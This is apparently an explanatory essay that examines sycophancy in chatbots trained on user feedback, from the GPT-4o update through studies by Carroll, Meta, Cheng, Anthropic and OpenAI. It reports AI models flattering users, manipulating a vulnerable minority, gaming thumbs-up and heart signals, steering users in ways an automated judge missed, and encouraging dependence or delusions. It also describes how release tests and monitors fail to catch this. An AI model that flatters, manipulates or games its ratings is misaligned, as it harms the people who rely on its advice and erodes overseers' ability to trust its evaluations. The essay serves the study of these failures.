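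Independent raters are not a complete solution. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers 266 common misconceptions, each with one reply that explained the error and another that argued persuasively for it. The workers had not asked the questions and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. On this evidence, Schulman is probably right that having people rate answers to their own questions makes sycophancy worse, but using separate raters would not remove it.

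The best evidence on how real users judge sycophantic answers came after the GPT-4o episode. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Yet those who received such replies became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

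This is evidence that real people give better ratings to answers that serve them badly, which Carroll's experiment lacked. It lends less support to Schulman's idea. On a seven-point scale, people rated sycophantic replies 0.46 points higher than non-sycophantic ones when they discussed their own conflicts, and 0.64 and 0.90 points higher when they imagined someone else's. The comparison is loose, because a live conversation differs from a single written reply and participants in the imagined cases were asked to take the user's side. But it gives no sign that a personal stake made people easier to flatter.

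The study probably overstates how much people prefer flattery to ordinary good advice. Its live chatbots were both versions of GPT-4o, and a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives their instructions. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may simply have disliked being condemned. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison because they found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked everyone for a rating, while a company sees ratings only from the users who choose to give them.

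### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot on the heart, or "Love", reactions that users can give to Meta AI's replies, then tested it on the public. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with whether new users were still active in their second week.

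They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Then they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. They then ran an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
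|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, at anywhere from about 1 to 19 per cent, but the larger one is clear. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the version with the highest weight began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Safety scores also fell, and the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

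The Meta result bears on the main difference between Carroll's experiment and OpenAI's update, because approval was only a minor signal alongside helpfulness and safety, and it still changed the model's manner noticeably. The paper also shows something the Washington Post's article did not, that a second major laboratory trained on users' reactions, at least in a trial. It doesn't show that this made the model sycophantic, because Han and colleagues report no test of whether it agreed with false beliefs or praised bad ideas. The models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, a change that wouldn't keep people talking.

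Meta's result also suggests that a developer could have expected a model to exploit whatever the ratings rewarded, but would have had trouble guessing that it would do so by saying goodbye. Excessive praise was easier to predict from thumbs-up ratings, because researchers had already seen people prefer agreement.

### Which prediction came true

Researchers had warned in print well before April 2025 that training a model to win approval encourages flattery. Sharma and colleagues traced the concern to a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and published their own evidence in 2023, thanking Carroll among others for feedback. About six months before the update, Carroll's team applied the warning specifically to user feedback, and OpenAI's own staff were aware of the risk. Carroll was right that people who knew the research could have foreseen the problem. They could not have known how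 strong the effect would be in a particular update, because that depended on weights and other changes that OpenAI has not disclosed.

Carroll and his co-authors acknowledged that earlier research had already found this general tendency. In the abstract of a workshop version of their paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, they wrote that this research had documented only "relatively mild forms of sycophancy", in which a system agrees with users or praises them too much. Most of GPT-4o's notorious replies were of this kind, but OpenAI also described more serious behaviour, saying the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

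The experiment's new finding was targeted manipulation of a minority of users, whereas GPT-4o flattered so many people that the public noticed within days. This does not contradict the experiment, because training does not encourage a model to single out a minority if most people enjoy compliments. In Carroll's first tests, where every simulated user was gameable, the harmful behaviour was also widespread. But the April failure does not confirm the new finding. The closest evidence in OpenAI's account is the remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, which has a simpler explanation: a model that already flatters everyone can flatter more effectively when it has notes about the person, even if training never taught it to choose whom to flatter.

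## Could the harm become subtler, and would anyone outside the company see it?

In April 2025, almost anyone with a ChatGPT account could encounter the flattery and post examples online. Carroll's other two claims concern a chatbot whose bad replies are less obvious, or reach too few people for anyone outside the company to notice a pattern.

### Private conversations and average ratings

Carroll's comparison with social media depends on who can see what is spreading. If a false health claim spreads on a social network, researchers can find the post, count its views and see who shares it. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, and normally only that person and the company can read it. Outsiders can't see what a social network shows a particular user either, which weakens the contrast, but they can at least study the posts.

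OpenAI has the conversations, but it judges new versions largely by averages, and harm to a small group hardly changes an average. OpenAI estimates that in any given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to the chatbot, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures don't measure how ChatGPT treated them.

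Suppose a new version began to encourage the second group's dependence, and everyone in that group went from disliking its replies to liking them. The share of satisfied users would rise by 0.15 percentage points. In a trial with 10,000 people, about 15 would belong to this group, so the company would see a tiny improvement at most.

Carroll went too far in saying that only the companies could detect such conversations, because users and their families can publish them. The Washington Post described a Florida lawsuit over a teenage boy's suicide, in which screenshots show chatbots on the companion app Character.ai encouraging suicidal thoughts. Cases like this show that something happened to one person, but not how often it happens or whether a chatbot treats vulnerable people differently from everyone else. People persuaded by a chatbot may also see nothing to report.

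### What OpenAI's checks missed

OpenAI could see far more than any outsider, and it still released the April update. Before a release, it ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, which it calls offline evaluations, and had experienced staff try the model. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although avoiding it is part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the release process.

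The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It went ahead because of the users' reaction, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B results over the testers.

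The A/B test was unlikely to catch this failure because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter people, or to manipulate a minority of them, would do well in the test because of that behavior.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was glad that the company had said plainly that it ran no tests for sycophancy. He hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but asked what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem. His questions are reasonable because standard sycophancy tests missed most of the harm in Carroll's experiment.

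A Georgetown Law brief described the failure as part of a longer decline in caution at OpenAI. It cited a Financial Times report from earlier that April that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The brief doesn't show that those cuts affected this update. The missing test and the decision to override the testers are enough to explain why OpenAI released it.

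### What the companies have measured since

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish each update's known limitations. Almost three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had done what it said. OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

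In August 2025, OpenAI published some evidence in its *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the new model's safety tests. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

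So OpenAI did build a test for sycophancy, and by that test the problem shrank a lot. It is harder to say how much remained, because OpenAI gave only the percentage falls and not the underlying rates. A fall of 69 per cent could take the rate from 10 per cent of replies to about 3, or from 1 per cent to 0.3. The figures are also averages over all free or all paying users, so they would look much the same whether or not a small minority had benefited.

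OpenAI had scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. That is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, and a stronger measure than editing the system prompt, but it only discourages what the scoring method detects. In Carroll's booking scenario, filtering out the lies that a judge could catch had left the model with a form of steering that the judge missed. OpenAI did not say whether it used a separate method to score the final test. If it used the same one, a low score could mean that the model flattered people less, or partly that it flattered them in ways the method did not detect.

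OpenAI later extended its work to users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. By September 2026, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI was using simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and every reply counts towards the result, not just the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects.

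These tests address Carroll's concern more directly than a quiz about whether the model gives in to a wrong answer, because the simulated user can show signs of vulnerability. But they do not replace a measure of sycophancy, since a model can flatter someone's business plan without breaking a rule on mental health. The card's sections on health, factual errors and alignment give no separate sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's.

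Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Anthropic's researchers sampled a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. After removing repeat users, they found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. A Claude model then graded whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

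It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations. The rate was 25 per cent when people asked about relationships and 38 per cent when they asked about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Across all subjects, it was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

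The overall figure doesn't show that the rate for spirituality was four times as high. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. This is reasonable if the aim is to reduce the total, but it makes spirituality a lower priority despite its higher rate, and "A.I. spiritual awakenings" were among the delusions in Hill's New York Times article.

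Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations in which the user pushed back. It tested them by having them continue real conversations in which older models had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Because much else had changed between the two models, Anthropic does not credit the new training with the whole improvement.

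The public learns things from studies like this that it could not learn otherwise, including some that are unflattering to the company. But Anthropic chose both the definition of sycophancy and the model that applied it, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the model's decisions by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Readers can't compare Anthropic's percentages with OpenAI's scores to learn which chatbot flatters people more, because the two companies measured different things. They also can't tell from a breakdown by subject whether Claude treats a dependent person differently from a sceptical one who asks the same question.

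### Flattery in the form of disagreement

Anthropic's grader counted a willingness to push back as a good sign, but the blogger Sean Goedecke argued in *Advanced AI sycophancy* (2026) that pushing back can itself be flattery. Many educated people dislike open praise but like to think they welcome criticism. In his view, the best way to please them is to raise an objection that sounds serious but is easy to answer, because a truly damaging one would please them much less.

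Goedecke suspects that newer models are learning to do this. When he works on blog drafts, a model sometimes suggests reordering his argument. If he makes the change and shows the result to a fresh copy of the same model, it may praise the draft and suggest the original order. He takes this as a sign that the model is looking for superficial criticism that he can accept or ignore.

A simpler explanation is that a model asked for suggestions will usually produce some, and the fresh copy has no access to what the first one advised. It could go back and forth like this with any user, without predicting what would please this one. Goedecke's observation shows that some of the criticism is empty, but not that the model has tailored it to him.

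Researchers could separate the two by giving a model the same flawed argument many times, varying what it knows about the writer, and having experts judge whether it raises the most serious flaw. Sharma and colleagues tested praise in a similar way. Goedecke offers no measurement of his own and points out that current benchmarks target obvious sycophancy. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's grader might detect Claude dropping an objection as soon as the user answered it, but would probably credit a weak objection that Claude maintained.

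There is a plausible way for sycophancy to become subtler. Carroll's experiment produced an example in the laboratory, and some users suspect it has happened in chatbots on the market, but nobody has yet shown that it has.

### Looking for rare harm in real conversations

Carroll now works at OpenAI, which holds the conversations. He had taken the job by mid-June 2025. His profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, lists him as a member of OpenAI's safety team, on leave from his doctorate. He does not appear to have commented publicly on sycophancy since his interviews with the two newspapers.

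His published work there includes a method for testing models on real conversations. He described an early version in December 2025 with Marcus Williams, his co-author on the Berkeley experiment, and Cameron Raymond. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a fuller account. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers use the results to forecast how often each kind will occur after release, and can later compare the forecast with what happened.

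Unlike ordinary tests, the method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which situations will cause trouble. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true rate. None of the 20 categories is sycophancy as such, but two are close to Carroll's earlier concerns: replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, and replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

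| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Dependence was forecast to fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times its previous rate. Even then it affected only about one reply in 3,100, so few users could have noticed the trend from their own conversations. OpenAI found the increase by checking real conversations after the release, and outsiders know about it because the company published the figures. This supports Carroll's point about who can see such changes.

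The rates cover all the sampled conversations together, without separating vulnerable users from others, so they are not evidence of targeting. An increase in these replies could mean that the model had changed, or that more people were having conversations in which such replies were likely. The method could also miss very rare harm. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about one message in 200,000. If 800 million people each sent one message a week, behaviour at that rate would produce 4,000 bad replies a week.

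Outsiders can still learn something from public data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common. It is less promising for detecting rare harm to vulnerable people, who may be reluctant to confide in a chatbot when they know that strangers will read the conversation.

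OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research access to GPT-6 Astra. Their published findings cover cyberattacks, sabotage and deception, not the model's treatment of vulnerable users, but the arrangement shows that a company can let outsiders look for problems before a release.

Outsiders could also look for targeting without seeing anyone's private conversations. A tester could adapt the Berkeley team's comparison of the two Mateos by setting up accounts with different histories on a commercial chatbot and asking the same questions from each. If the chatbot gave worse advice when the user seemed lonely or easily led, that would be direct evidence of targeting. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the tester has to guess which signs the model responds to, and the Berkeley model had learned to identify the users it targeted by a red armband.
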